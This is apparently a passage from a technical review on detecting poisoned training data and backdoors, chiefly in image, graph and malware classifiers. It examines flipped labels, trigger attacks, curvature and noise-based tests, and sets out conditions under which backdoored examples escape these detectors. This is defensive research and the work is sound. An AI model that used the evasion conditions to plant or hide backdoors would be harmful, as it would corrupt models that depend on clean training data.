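| With a trigger worth 2.5 | +0.5 | 40.1% |

In this example, a trigger worth 4 leaves the distance to the boundary unchanged. In general, a trigger increases that distance only if it is worth more than twice the clean example's distance.

Training can easily produce triggers that strong. All the poisoned examples share one pattern, and the model has to give that pattern enough weight to fit the hardest one. Suppose their clean scores range from −1 to −4 and training continues until each scores at least +1. The trigger must then add 5 to each score, so the examples that started closest to the boundary, at −1, end up farthest from it, at +4.

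The linear calculation assumes that noise leaves the trigger's contribution intact. Strong enough noise may stop a neural network from detecting the trigger, and its prediction could then switch abruptly back to the image's original class.

A backdoor may also bring the boundary closer to *clean* images. Zhang, Mian and colleagues (2020) argue in *Cassandra* that it creates regions of the attacker's class near other classes, and they use this to detect backdoored models rather than poisoned examples. One reason to expect some effect is that if pasting the trigger onto a clean image changes its predicted class, the image can be no farther from the boundary than the trigger moves it. Triggered images can still lie deep inside the attacker's class. The closer boundary could help a defender who flags stable examples if random noise often carries clean images across it, but in high dimensions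 noise may rarely do so.

### When an effective backdoor leaves little curvature

In *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, Granziol (2026) analyzes how poisoned examples change the curvature of the loss, meaning the second derivatives of the model's error with respect to the input. The theory models very wide neural networks as kernel ridge regression, which predicts a score from a weighted sum of similarities between an input and the training examples, with a penalty on large weights.

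The main assumption is that the attacker adds m nearly identical poisoned examples around a point ζ, all with the same target label y. These must also dominate the change in both the score and its slope at the triggered test input x₀. If k(x₀, ζ) is the similarity between the two points, and every point has similarity 1 to itself, the poison changes the score by

Δf = k(x₀, ζ) · y · m/(nλ + m)

where n is the number of training examples and λ is the strength of the penalty. If nλ = 10, the last factor is 0.5 for 10 poisons and 0.91 for 100, so extra poisons eventually add little.

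The main part of the curvature is the squared slope of the score. For a bell-shaped similarity function of width ℓ, and a distance r between x₀ and ζ, it is

‖∇f‖² = (r²/ℓ⁴)(Δf)²

At a fixed r, doubling the attack's effect on the score therefore quadruples the curvature. But when r is much smaller than ℓ, which Granziol calls the near-clone regime, the similarity is close to 1 and the attack keeps almost all its strength, while the curvature nearly disappears. For the same change in score, a triggered input at r = 0.1ℓ has a hundredth of the curvature of one at r = ℓ. A linear model has no equivalent regime, because its slope does not shrink as the two inputs get closer.

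In the noise test, a score's spread under small noise is about σ times its slope, so the poison contributes a spread of roughly σr|Δf|/ℓ². A near clone should therefore look stable. The flipped example in the pocket also has zero slope at its center, so it looks stable until the noise is large enough to move copies out of the pocket. A defender who uses very small noise may find both kinds of poison stable. Larger noise separates them only if the flipped label's pocket is narrower than the region around the backdoor cluster.

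The experiments support parts of this theory. Granziol trained a CIFAR-10 network with a poison fraction of 1% and compared the features of clean and triggered images. For the nine classes other than the target, the average features of clean images lay 5.1 to 6.2 units from the target class's average, compared with 1.1 to 1.8 for triggered images. The triggered images were also more tightly clustered. This fits the near-clone assumption in feature space, but the slope in pixel space also depends on how much the features change with each pixel. If they change a lot, the slope between two inputs with similar features can still be steep.

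In tests on 110-layer networks with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Granziol used an L-shaped trigger and checked whether the direction of greatest curvature resembled it. As the poison fraction increased, the attack began to work before the trigger became visible in the curvature. Another attack, which warps the image so slightly that people hardly notice, left a visible grid pattern even at a poison fraction of 0.1%. These measurements average the curvature over many images, so they are only indirect evidence about the stability of any one poisoned example.

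The length of training also mattered. Granziol added a penalty on steep input gradients, which weakens both the backdoor and the model's ability to fit its data. With a strong penalty, the attack succeeded 6.6% of the time after 90 passes through the data and 70.7% of the time after 450. A short preliminary training run might therefore miss a backdoor that the final model learns.

### Before and after memorization

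Theory predicts a sharper change for flipped labels. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) analyzes a two-layer network on data where each example has one part that indicates its true class and another that is random. In the first stage of training, the network learns the part that indicates the class, so it classifies every correctly labeled example correctly and assigns every flipped example to its true class. Later it uses the random parts to memorize some of the wrong labels, and its error on new data rises. The proof requires very high-dimensional inputs and a particular balance between the two parts, so the stages may overlap in practice.

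During the first stage there is no pocket. A flipped example's distance and flip rate are typical of its true class, because neither depends on the label. The noise test would therefore not flag it, though the defender could still notice that the prediction disagrees with the label or that the loss is high. Once the model has memorized the wrong label, the prediction and the label agree, and the defender would need to look for the pocket instead.

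*Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples* (Garg, Ravikumar and Roy, 2023) tracked a related signal through training. Garg and colleagues randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by a tiny fixed amount, measured how much the gradient of the loss changed, and averaged the squared change over 10 such perturbations. Unlike the noise test, this score requires the example's label and access to gradients. Memorized examples, including mislabeled ones, tended to have high scores.

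On CIFAR-100, the average score over the training set rose until about the 20th pass through the data, when the network began to overfit, and then fell. Garg and colleagues explained this with a small two-dimensional example. Early training moved the points to the correct side of the boundary for their labels. Later training hardly moved the boundary and mostly increased the gaps between the raw scores. This saturated the probabilities, so small perturbations had less and less effect. A model late in training can therefore keep its pockets and still show little variability under small noise.

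The decline changed the scores more than their ranking. The 5,000 most memorized CIFAR-100 images had above-average curvature throughout training. Late in training, though, the scores matched an independent measure of memorization less well, especially without weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Garg and colleagues therefore average the scores over all passes instead of guessing the best moment to stop.

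*Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a similar turning point in image generators. Memorization begins when the curvatures for validation and training images separate, but an individual image's curvature does not indicate how many copies of it are in the training set.

### The sign each mechanism predicts

The predictions below assume that the noise is large enough to reach the relevant boundary but does not destroy the trigger. For memorized labels, they also assume that the score compares the noisy copies with the original.

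| Poison and state of the model | Expected distance to the boundary | Warning sign under noise |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped label, not yet memorized | Typical of its true class | None |
| Flipped label, memorized | Small | High flip rate, possibly above one half |
| Feature collision, before retraining or with only the last layer retrained | Small | High variability |
| Feature collision, every layer retrained | Unclear | Unclear |
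| Weak trigger | Small | High variability |
| Strong trigger | Large | Unusual stability |

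## Measurements: does variability track distance in trained networks?

Researchers have measured how close the boundary usually lies to an image, and in how many directions. They have also measured how much noise a network can take before its output stops depending on the input. The formulas don't determine these quantities, and the measurements come mostly from clean data.

### Boundary distances in many directions

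Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, took 100 CIFAR-10 test images that their networks classified correctly. For each image they searched for the smallest change that switched the predicted class, then the smallest such change at right angles to the first, then at right angles to both, and so on for 50 directions. The table shows how many of the 100 images had a boundary within a given distance, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The adversarially trained network was also trained on images altered to fool it.

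| Distance | Normal training, 1st direction | Normal training, 10th direction | Adversarial training, 1st direction | Adversarial training, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

A single flat boundary would show up only in the first direction, because every direction at right angles to the shortest path runs parallel to the boundary. Since the normally trained network had a boundary within 0.25 in the tenth direction for 89 images, its boundary must bend or have several pieces near those images. This makes it harder to convert a flip rate into a distance, because the rate also depends on the boundary's shape. To take two extreme cases, one flat boundary at a distance of 2.5σ gives a flip rate of 0.6%, while fifty flat boundaries at the same distance,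 all at right angles to one another, give 27%.

Paiton and colleagues also tried 100 random directions within the space spanned by the directions they had found. The average distance to the boundary grew smoothly as they added directions to that space, with the most growth over the first few. The nearby boundary is therefore more than a set of narrow spikes. However, 50 directions span only a small part of the 3,072-dimensional input space. A random change typically has only about 13% of its length in that part, so it would have to be about eight times as long as a change confined to it to move the image equally far there. The averages also leave out directions in which the boundary lay outside the valid range of pixel values, which could be up to 60% of those sampled for the normally trained network.

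The curvature measurements are more encouraging for the flat-boundary formula. On 50 of the images, the boundary curved toward the image in some directions and away from it in others. It curved much less in random directions than in those the search found, so random noise mostly moves the image along the flatter directions.

The training method affected the distances far more than the choice between two network architectures did. A noise scale that suits one preliminary model may therefore be useless for another. With σ = 0.1, noise flips 15.9% of copies when a flat boundary is at distance 0.1, but fewer than one in a million when it is at distance 0.5. Distances also vary by dataset. On MNIST, Paiton and colleagues had to search out to a distance of 2 to find a boundary for 98% of the images, compared with 0.25 on CIFAR-10.

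### The volume near a boundary

*Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* counts how many random points lie close to a decision boundary, instead of starting from an image and searching for the boundary. The region within a small distance ε of a boundary has a volume of about 2ε times the boundary's area, so this count also indicates the boundary's total area. The method draws 100,000 random points around the training images, applies a fast one-step attack to each, and records how often the predicted class changes.

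For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the random points differed from a training image by up to 0.05 in each pixel, and the attack could change each pixel by another 0.0025. In Euclidean distance, a typical point was about 1.6 from its image, and the attack could reach a randomly oriented flat boundary about 0.11 from the point. The count therefore measures how often random noise lands near a boundary, on either side, while a flip rate counts only the copies that land on the other side.

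The experiments varied the dropout rate, with ten networks trained at each value. For convolutional networks on MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10, the volume near the training images was smallest at or slightly below the dropout rate with the best test accuracy. Fully connected networks behaved less consistently. On Fashion MNIST, for example, the volume kept falling as the dropout rate rose, even after test accuracy had peaked.

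So the preliminary model's training settings change how many noisy copies of clean images end up near a boundary, and a threshold chosen under one setting may not suit another. The volume is an average over the whole dataset, though, and does not score individual examples. It is also a lower bound, because the one-step attack misses some boundaries. The attack missed more in networks trained well past their best test performance, whose gradients were almost zero away from the boundary.

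### APEX: the noise level at which a prediction changes

In *APEX*, Ren, Luo and Li (2026) add noise to the outputs of the network's hidden layers, called activations, rather than to its input or weights. They add an independent normal random number with standard deviation σ to every activation. They run each input 1,000 times (100 for ImageNet, a much larger image collection) and record the predicted classes. An example's *escape noise* is the smallest σ at which the network predicts its original class in at most half of the runs.

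Escape noise correlated strongly with two established measures of how typical an example is. The memorization score compares how often models predict an example's label with and without training on it. The consistency score measures how reliably models predict the label without having trained on the example. On ImageNet and CIFAR-100, it took a lot of noise to change the prediction for typical images and little for heavily memorized ones. Ren and colleagues found similar trends when they added noise to the input instead.

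That is useful evidence for the noise test, but neither measure is a distance to the boundary. Escape noise isn't one either, even in simple cases. With two classes and a flat boundary, input noise flips fewer than half of the copies at any finite σ, so the example never escapes. An example at distance d from each of two flat boundaries at right angles escapes at σ = 1.83d, and with nine such boundaries it escapes at σ = 0.69d. Two examples equally far from their nearest boundary can therefore have very different escape noise, depending on how many other classes are close.

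Ren and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with increasing shares of random labels. As the share rose, the average escape noise fell steadily under activation noise but showed no consistent trend under input noise. The input-noise result is surprising because Theunissen and colleagues, who searched for the boundary directly, found that label noise brought it closer to both mislabeled and correctly labeled images. Random input noise may have missed much of that change. The result does not rule out the noise test, though, because the test compares examples within one model, and an average over all the images could stay the same while the mislabeled ones became easier to flip.

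In another experiment, Ren and colleagues removed all the images of one CIFAR-10 class and gave its label to a random half of the images from a second class, so nothing in the images distinguished the two classes. As activation noise increased, predictions for the second class shifted steadily toward the first. Noise in the input or the weights did not cause this shift. A copy that flips under input noise may therefore not flip to the class the model treats as most similar, and the class it flips to may be weak evidence of where a suspicious label came from.

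Escape noise is less affected by saturation than probability scores are. For 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, it hardly changed during training, although the average top probability kept rising.

### How much noise is too much

With enough noise, the network's prediction no longer depends on the input at all. Ren and colleagues prove this for activation noise in networks that use ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The proof splits the raw score of each class k into two parts:

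score = σvₖ + eₖ(x)

Here vₖ depends on the random noise and the network's weights, but not on the input x. The remainder eₖ(x) depends on x, but for inputs of limited size its magnitude never exceeds some constant C, however large σ becomes. If the largest vₖ exceeds the next largest by m for one draw of the noise, the leading class is ahead by at least σm − 2C. When σ exceeds 2C/m, this lead is positive for all these inputs, so they all get the same class. With C = 10 and m = 0.5, that happens above σ = 40. A new draw of the noise may favor another class, but as σ grows, the probability of each class approaches a value that depends only on the model.

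Input noise has a similar effect. Ren and colleagues clip noisy pixels to between 0 and 1, so very large noise turns almost every pixel into a 0 or a 1 with nearly equal probability, whatever the original image. In their tests on CIFAR-100, the distributions of predicted classes for different images became almost identical as the noise increased. Under input noise, the predictions also tended to collapse onto one class.

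This collapse would invalidate the noise test. Suppose a model labels 95% of very noisy images "frog", whatever they originally showed. Images it originally classified as frogs then have a flip rate of 5%, and all others have a flip rate of at least 95%. The flip rate shows only whether the model originally predicted "frog". If an attacker happened to choose "frog" as the target, a detector that flags stable images would appear to work, but it would also flag the clean frog images.

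The noise scale σ must therefore be small enough that different examples still produce clearly different distributions of predictions. A defender can check this by comparing the distributions for a few dozen images while raising σ. There is no reason to expect one value of σ to work everywhere. Levene and Harris scaled the noise to each feature's own standard deviation and tracked a 95% upper bound on the error of the predicted probabilities. For a fully connected network on MNIST, the bound reached twice the noise-free error at σ = 0.15. On breast cancer data it reached twice the noise-free error at σ = 0.30, and on heart disease data it was still just below that level at σ = 1.

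Beyond the useful range, the MNIST curve levels off at about 31 times the noise-free error. That is an error of 0.43, close to the 0.45 that would result from giving all ten digits equal probability. These are errors over whole datasets, so some individual examples may lose their signal much earlier.

Large noise can still help show whether a model has a backdoor. Ren and colleagues tested five backdoor attacks on three combinations of network and dataset. With enough activation noise, the backdoored models predicted the attacker's class in the vast majority of runs, while the clean models spread their predictions over many classes. Input noise did not have this effect. The signal was weaker in a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, where predictions first concentrated on the attacker's class and then partly spread out again. A defender could use this signal to narrow the search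 to training examples with the suspicious label, but would need another score to separate the poisoned ones from the rest.

### Other sources of randomness

A model's outputs can vary for reasons other than noise in the input, and the variation then has a weaker connection to distance.

| Source | What varies | Does the spread reflect distance in input space? |
|---|---|---|
| Input noise | The input | Yes, if the boundary is nearly flat and σ suits the distance |
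| Dropout | Which neurons are active | Only indirectly |
| Bayesian network | The weights | Only partly, because the size of the input also matters |
| Analog hardware | The signals passing between neurons | Only indirectly, and it depends on where the noise enters |
| Spiking neurons with random thresholds | The input each neuron needs before it fires | Only indirectly |
| Quantum measurement | The measured result | No, it reflects the output probability |

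A Bayesian neural network gives each weight a probability distribution instead of a single value. In a linear classifier whose weights each vary with standard deviation s, the score has a spread of s‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the input's distance from the origin. In the classifier from the first section, with w = (3, 4) and b = −5, the points (3, 4) and (11, −2) are both 4 units from the boundary. Input noise would give both scores the same spread, but varying the weights makes the second score vary more than twice as much because that point is farther from the origin.

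Dropout has a similar weakness. The spread depends on how much the switched-off neurons were contributing to the score, which can differ between two examples at the same distance from the boundary. *SINVAD* reports higher spread for hard images, which is consistent with their being near a boundary but doesn't measure their distance from it. The same caution applies to results from backdoor detectors that use dropout.

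Ahmed, Dera and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Detection in Deep Neural Networks for Medical Imaging*, tested whether the variance of a Bayesian network's predictions could be used to detect unreliable ones. They trained networks to classify images of bowel tissue, skin lesions and abdominal organs. They used approximate formulas to carry the mean and variance through each layer, so one run gives both a prediction and its variance without repeated sampling of the weights. When they added Gaussian noise to the test images, the median variance rose on all three datasets. It ranged over about four orders of magnitude for bowel tissue, one for skin lesions and seven for organs.

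High variance helped identify likely errors. The network classified 84.3% of clean bowel tissue images correctly. When Ahmed and colleagues excluded predictions with a variance above 0.0008, only half of the cases remained, but 96.8% of those were classified correctly.

A deliberate attack broke the pattern. Ahmed and colleagues altered the bowel-tissue images to cause errors, and compared two strengths of the same attack:

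| Attack strength | Accuracy | Median variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 48.8% | 0.162 |
| 0.01 | 21.0% | 0.028 |

The stronger attack caused many more errors, yet the variance fell by a factor of almost six. The attack probably pushed images past the boundary and farther into the wrong class, where the network was confidently wrong and its predictions were stable again. Ahmed and colleagues did not measure distances, so this explanation is a guess, but the effect resembles that of a strong trigger.

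In analog hardware, the physical devices that perform the calculations also add noise. *Internal noise in deep neural networks* (Maksimov, Moskvitin and Semenova, 2026) simulated this on MNIST with small networks of 20 neurons per hidden layer. Noise in an early layer lowered accuracy more than the same noise in a later one, because the following layers amplified it. Noise lowered accuracy less when it entered before a neuron's activation function, whose S-shaped curve flattens large fluctuations. In a network with one hidden layer, strong noise of a fixed size cut accuracy from about 94% to 31.6%, while equally intense noise that grew with the signal cut it to 47.8%.

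Maksimov and colleagues measured accuracy rather than how much the outputs varied for each image, but their setup shows why hardware noise is a poor guide to an example's distance from the decision boundary. Fixed-size noise after the last hidden layer gives the raw scores the same spread for every input, so whether the prediction flips depends on the gaps between the scores rather than on distance, as with the graphics-card noise described earlier. Two chips running the same network could also give the same training example different flip rates.

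A spiking network transmits information as brief pulses. In *Stochastic Spiking Neuron Based SNN Can be Inherently Bayesian*, Zheng, Liu and Yang (2026) built one whose neurons fire when their input exceeds a random threshold. The randomness comes from tiny magnetic devices that switch state unpredictably, and training adjusts the thresholds. A neuron's firing rate reflects how far its input, a signal inside the network, is from its own threshold. Many neurons together determine the class, so one neuron's firing rate doesn't by itself measure an example's distance from the decision boundary.

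Training with this randomness also made the network less sensitive to other noise. When Zheng and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to MNIST images, the network's accuracy was 81.9%, compared with 69.5% for a standard spiking network. With strong noise in the weights, the accuracies were 96.5% and 29.9%. If a defender used such a network as the preliminary model, its predictions might rarely flip even for examples close to a boundary, because it has learned to cancel out random disturbances.

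Repeated runs of a quantum classifier can differ even with the same input and circuit, because measuring a quantum state gives a random result. If one of two classes comes up with probability p, a single measurement has variance p(1 − p), just as a noisy copy's vote does, whether or not that class is correct. More measurements give a better estimate of p, but they do not measure how fast p would change if the input moved.

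### From clean examples to poisoned ones

Variability under input noise has the most direct connection to distance from the decision boundary, and clean examples whose predicted labels flip easily tend to be atypical or heavily memorized. That correlation cannot show that poisoned examples score differently from clean ones. Paiton and colleagues measured only correctly classified test images, and Ren and colleagues did not compare the escape noise of poisoned and clean examples within one training set. To test whether the scores separate the two groups, researchers have to plant poisoned examples in the training data and count how many examples from each group the detector flags.

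## Detection experiments in which nearness or high variability marks the poison

Researchers have tested nearness to the boundary mainly on label flipping in tabular data, and without adding noise. Tests of high variability use other kinds of data and other disturbances, such as deleting connections in a graph, overwriting parts of a file or varying a network's weights.

### Label flips near a linear boundary

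Mauri and colleagues rank training examples by risk using a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples of each class. Only some examples, called support vectors, determine the boundary. Mauri and colleagues train a linear SVM on all the data and give its support vectors the highest risk level. They then remove those examples, train a new SVM on the rest, and give its support vectors the next-highest level. After a fixed number of rounds, they give all remaining examples the lowest level.

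The ranking follows distance from the first boundary only roughly. If one class has examples at −4, −3 and −1 on a line and the other has examples at 1, 2 and 5, the first boundary is at 0, with −1 and 1 as support vectors. Removing them moves the boundary to −0.5 and makes −3 and 2 the support vectors. These two get the same risk, although −3 is 1.5 times as far from the first boundary as 2 is.

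The ranking also depends on the labels. If the classes overlap, the SVM has to tolerate some errors, and in the standard version every example on the wrong side of the boundary for its label counts as a support vector, however far away it is. An example with a flipped label deep inside the other class can then get the highest risk in the first round, although it would count as safe by distance alone.

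Mauri and colleagues keep the risky examples but divide the training set among several models, so that each flipped label affects only one of them. They put risky examples that lie close together into different parts and have the models vote on each prediction. With 6% to 25% of the training set poisoned, this ensemble was more robust than both a single model and the benchmarks. However, the robustness results don't show how many of the flipped labels had a high risk score.

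Bena and colleagues combine three indicators. The first is |w·x + b| for a linear helper SVM, which ranks examples by their distance to the SVM's boundary because the omitted division by ‖w‖ is the same for every example. The second uses an example's 50 nearest neighbors within its cluster, taking the average distance to those with the same label and to those with the other label. The third is the example's distance from the center of each class. For the last two, an example is riskier if it is far from its own class and close to the other one.

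An example's total is the number of indicators that mark it as risky, from 0 to 3. The most successful version assigns all the examples with the highest total to one model and spreads the rest evenly over the ensemble. The other models can then outvote the one that trained on the most suspicious data.

Bena and colleagues used 2,719 training emails from Spambase and 1,525 training examples from Musk2, a dataset for recognizing musk molecules. Both attacks flipped only the labels of spam emails or musk molecules. One chose the examples closest to the boundary of a linear SVM, and the other chose those closest to the center of the opposite class. The researchers flipped 2% to 11% of the labels, trained ensembles of 3 to 33 models, and measured recall, the share of spam or musk in the test set that the defended classifier recognized.

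| Training method | Recall on Spambase | Recall on Musk2 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model, no defense | 0.804 | 0.793 |
| Single model, exactly the poison deleted | 0.874 | 0.841 |
| Ensemble, exactly the poison sent to one model | 0.845 | 0.722 |

The last two rows assume perfect knowledge of the poison. On Spambase, using that knowledge to assign training examples to models raised recall by 0.041. Using the three indicators raised it by 0.020, or 48% as much. Hash routing, which assigns examples by an arbitrary code computed from their data, raised it by 0.014, or 33% as much. The difference between the indicators and hash routing is about three of the 457 spam emails in the test set. When Bena and colleagues instead spread the risky examples evenly over the models, the same indicators produced only 31% of the available gain, slightly less than hash routing.

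The advantage also depended on how much poison there was. With at least 6% of the labels flipped, the best version captured 59% of the available gain, compared with 34% for hash routing. The best version captured only 8% when 5% or less of the labels were flipped. It did better against the attack based on class centers (75%) than against the boundary attack (46%, with at least 6% flipped), even though one of its indicators closely matches the boundary attacker's method.

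On Musk2, deleting the poison raised recall, but routing lowered it even with perfect knowledge of the poison, so the problem there is with routing. Bena and colleagues explain that the data form roughly three clusters and that the attacks hit only one or two of them. If all the poisoned examples from a cluster go to one model, the other models have few examples left from that region.

The thresholds need some care. Bena and colleagues describe examples *close* to the boundary as risky, but their published settings flag an example if its scaled boundary value is *at least* 0.81 for one attack or 0.82 for the other. They label the scaling "max". If it simply divides each distance by the largest one, the rule flags the examples farthest from the boundary. The rule fits their description if the scaled value is instead

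1 − distance / largest distance

It would then flag examples whose distance is at most 19% or 18% of the largest. The class-center indicator supports this reading. Against the boundary attack, it is scaled the same way and flags values of at most 0.175 for the example's own class and at least 0.82 for the other class. These thresholds select examples far from their own class and close to the other only if the scaling turns small distances into large values. The direction of the scaling is an inference, so anyone who reuses the thresholds should check it first.

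Bena and colleagues also chose separate thresholds for each attack after an empirical analysis. The boundary thresholds are almost the same, but the neighbor and class-center rules differ considerably. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect may therefore get worse results than those reported.

Both studies also use attacks that pick examples close to the boundary or to the other class, which favors detection by nearness. The distant label flips that Paudice and colleagues expect would be harder to catch with a distance score.

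Noisy copies would add only sampling error in these studies, because a two-class linear model's flip rate ranks examples in the same order as their distance from the boundary. The noise test could rank them differently only with a more flexible preliminary model, a case neither study tested. Such a model might memorize the flipped labels and form pockets around those examples.

### Cutting a trigger out of a graph

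High variability has worked best as a warning sign in graphs, where the examples are nodes connected by edges, such as scientific papers connected by citations. A graph neural network classifies a node by combining its features with those of its neighbors. To plant a backdoor, an attacker can attach a few fake nodes, which act as the trigger, to some training nodes and give those training nodes the attacker's label.

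*Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) looks for poisoned nodes by deleting edges at random. The trigger can influence a node only through the edges that connect them, so deleting those edges usually changes the prediction. A clean node tends to have neighbors that support the same prediction, so it can lose some of them without much effect. If only one edge connects the trigger to a poisoned node, that node is a single deletion away from the decision boundary, no matter how confident the network is. Small pixel noise in an image doesn't have the same effect, because it leaves most of the trigger visible.

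The procedure resembles the noise test. Zhang and colleagues train a preliminary network on the poisoned graph. They then delete each edge with probability 0.5 and classify the nodes again, repeating the deletion 20 times. A node's score is the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how much the new class probabilities differ from the original ones.

Zhang and colleagues calculate the scores using only the features of a node's neighbors, not its own. Otherwise, each deletion would give the node's own features more weight, and the predictions for clean nodes could change unpredictably. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that random deletion leaves the expected signal from a clean node's neighbors unchanged. Large deviations from that expected signal become less likely as the number of remaining neighbors grows.

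Random edge deletion can disconnect a trigger that is attached to the node by two edges, whereas the simpler test of deleting edges one at a time always leaves one of them in place. Random deletion removes both edges in a quarter of the rounds on average, so the chance that it never does so in 20 rounds is about 0.3%. It is also faster. On OGB-arxiv, a citation graph with 169,343 papers, ten rounds took 0.09 seconds, while deleting the edges individually took 42.56 seconds.

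To set the threshold, Zhang and colleagues sort the nodes by score and assume that the top node's label is the attacker's class. They go down the list until two nodes in a row have a different label, and flag the nodes above that point. This requires no calibration set, but it could fail badly if the top node is clean. The table gives the range over three attacks for each graph.

| Graph | Poisoned nodes | True positive rate | Share of flagged nodes that were poisoned |
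|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 40 | 91.2–100% | 94.0–100% |
| Citeseer | 80 | 93.4–97.4% | 98.6–100% |
| PubMed | 160 | 82.0–88.7% | 90.5–96.6% |
| Physics | 160 | 86.2–96.8% | 91.8–99.2% |
| Flickr | 160 | 69.5–98.6% | 97.2–100% |
| OGB-arxiv | 565 | 84.9–95.6% | 90.3–96.3% |

One of the attacks, DPGBA, builds triggers that look like ordinary parts of the graph. On OGB-arxiv, the detector found about 511 of DPGBA's 565 poisoned nodes and raised about 33 false alarms.

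Without a defense, DPGBA succeeded on 95.6% of the triggered test nodes in that graph. It succeeded on 93.3% after a defense that removes outliers and on 90.5% after one that cuts edges between dissimilar nodes. Randomized smoothing reduced the success rate to 41.2%, and edge dropping reduced it to zero. The last result isn't due to detection alone, because Zhang and colleagues also train the final network to avoid the attacker's class on the flagged nodes. With only two rounds and a deletion probability of 0.1, they found 17.4% of the poisoned nodes, yet the attack success rate was 1.9%. When they instead removed the nodes they found and trained normally, the rate was about 80%. A low attack success rate is therefore weak evidence that a detector found most of the poison.

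Edge dropping fails when the trigger isn't attached by an edge. Pan and Chen (2026), in *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense*, tested it against SPEAR, an attack that hides the trigger in the node's own features. Predictions for poisoned nodes varied about as much as those for clean nodes, and the attack succeeded 62% to almost 100% of the time on four graphs. Edge dropping also did somewhat worse against attached triggers in their tests than Zhang and colleagues had reported, with up to 13% of attacks succeeding compared with less than 0.4%.

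Pan and Chen instead train a model to reconstruct each node and its neighborhood, and flag the nodes with the largest errors. On OGB-arxiv, this method found every node that SPEAR had poisoned. However, their default setting flags 3% of all nodes, or about 4,000 in the training part of the graph, so roughly six out of seven flagged nodes would be clean. They limit the damage by weighting the flagged nodes according to their scores.

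### Growing noise and uncertain weights

In *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, Yudin, Reddy and colleagues (2024) used increasing amounts of noise to tell poisoned inputs from inputs that are merely new. Their classifiers detect malicious network traffic and Android malware. The attacker adds a trigger to harmless training samples without changing their labels, so the model learns to associate the trigger with harmless software. Later the attacker adds the trigger to malware, which the model lets through.

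The noise replaces a growing number of influential features with values from a randomly chosen training sample. Yudin and colleagues average the model's raw score for malware over many noisy copies and calculate the percentage change from the noise-free score. If the noise destroys the trigger, the model may again classify the malware correctly, which changes the score sharply.

For network traffic, they turned the bytes of each session into a 28-by-28 grayscale image and put a 100-byte trigger in 5% of the harmless training samples. In one test they kept Gmail traffic out of the training data so that it would be new to the model. With 100 bytes replaced, the average changes were:

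| Input | Change in the malware score |
|---|---|
| Malware with the trigger | About 225% |
| Gmail traffic, new to the model | About 150% |
| Familiar clean traffic | 25–75% |

Yudin and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the largest gap between the detection rate and the highest false positive rate for any clean class. The best thresholds were about 140% to 160%. The average for Gmail falls within this range, so a detector with such a threshold may well flag a lot of harmless but unfamiliar traffic.

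When Yudin and colleagues held out Tinba, a type of malware, the scores of poisoned inputs still changed the most, but Tinba's changed about as much as those of familiar clean traffic. They suggest this is because Tinba samples are scattered among the other classes. The direction of the noise may also matter. The replacement bytes came from malware, so they made Gmail traffic look more like the opposite class but gave Tinba more bytes typical of its own class.

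Percentage change also differs somewhat from variability because it depends on the size of the original score. A score that goes from 1 to 3 changes by 200%, and one that goes from 10 to 12 changes by 20%, although both move by 2. A high percentage change may therefore mean that the original score was close to zero.

DUBIOUS, an earlier noise-based detector, compares a model's responses to an input at several noise levels with stored responses to clean samples. It caught 96% of the poisoned traffic, but its overall error rate was 32%, mostly because of false alarms. On held-out Gmail samples, its error rate was 72%, worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. In the Android experiments, with 2% of the training data poisoned, the model's outputs again changed most for poisoned apps as noise increased, and second most for new types of malware. CADE, which measures how far a sample lies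 from known families, could not separate those two groups accurately.

These tests score inputs to a model that is already poisoned, and the results may not apply to the poisoned *training* examples. The prediction for malware with a trigger can change when the noise removes the trigger, because the other features still indicate malware. The training examples in this attack are harmless software with correct labels. If the noise removes their trigger, their other features still indicate harmless software, so there is no obvious reason for the prediction to change.

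In *Deep Probabilistic Models to Detect Data Poisoning Attacks*, Subedar, Ahuja and colleagues (2019) had earlier tried to use high variability to detect backdoored images. They trained a Bayesian network, drew 40 sets of weights, and measured how much the predictions disagreed, expecting more disagreement on triggered images. The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen triggered image from CIFAR-10 gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

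| Poisoned share of the training set | Bayesian network | Comparison method fitted to clean images |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 58.6% | 95.8% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 95.6% |
| 50% | 50.1% | 92.0% |

The comparison method checks whether an image's internal features resemble those of clean held-out images. Subedar and colleagues explain that the Bayesian network learns the poison along with the clean data, so triggered images are familiar to it. On MNIST it scored 83.2% with 10% poison and 51.6% with 50%.

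Subedar and colleagues emphasized a different measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, and the Bayesian network looks much better on it. On CIFAR-10 the network scored 92%, 82%, 71%, 59% and 49% as the poisoned share rose from 10% to 50%. But a random ranking would score about 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% if the test sets had the same mix and clean images counted as the class to find. So the 92% is probably little better than chance.

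### Telling hard clean examples from poison

Flagging examples for nearness or high variability can also catch clean examples that are hard to classify. Theunissen and colleagues found that images with corrupted pixels but correct labels lie close to the decision boundary, and Ren and colleagues found that noise easily changes the predictions for heavily memorized images. The number of flagged examples that are clean but hard to classify depends on the data and the attack.

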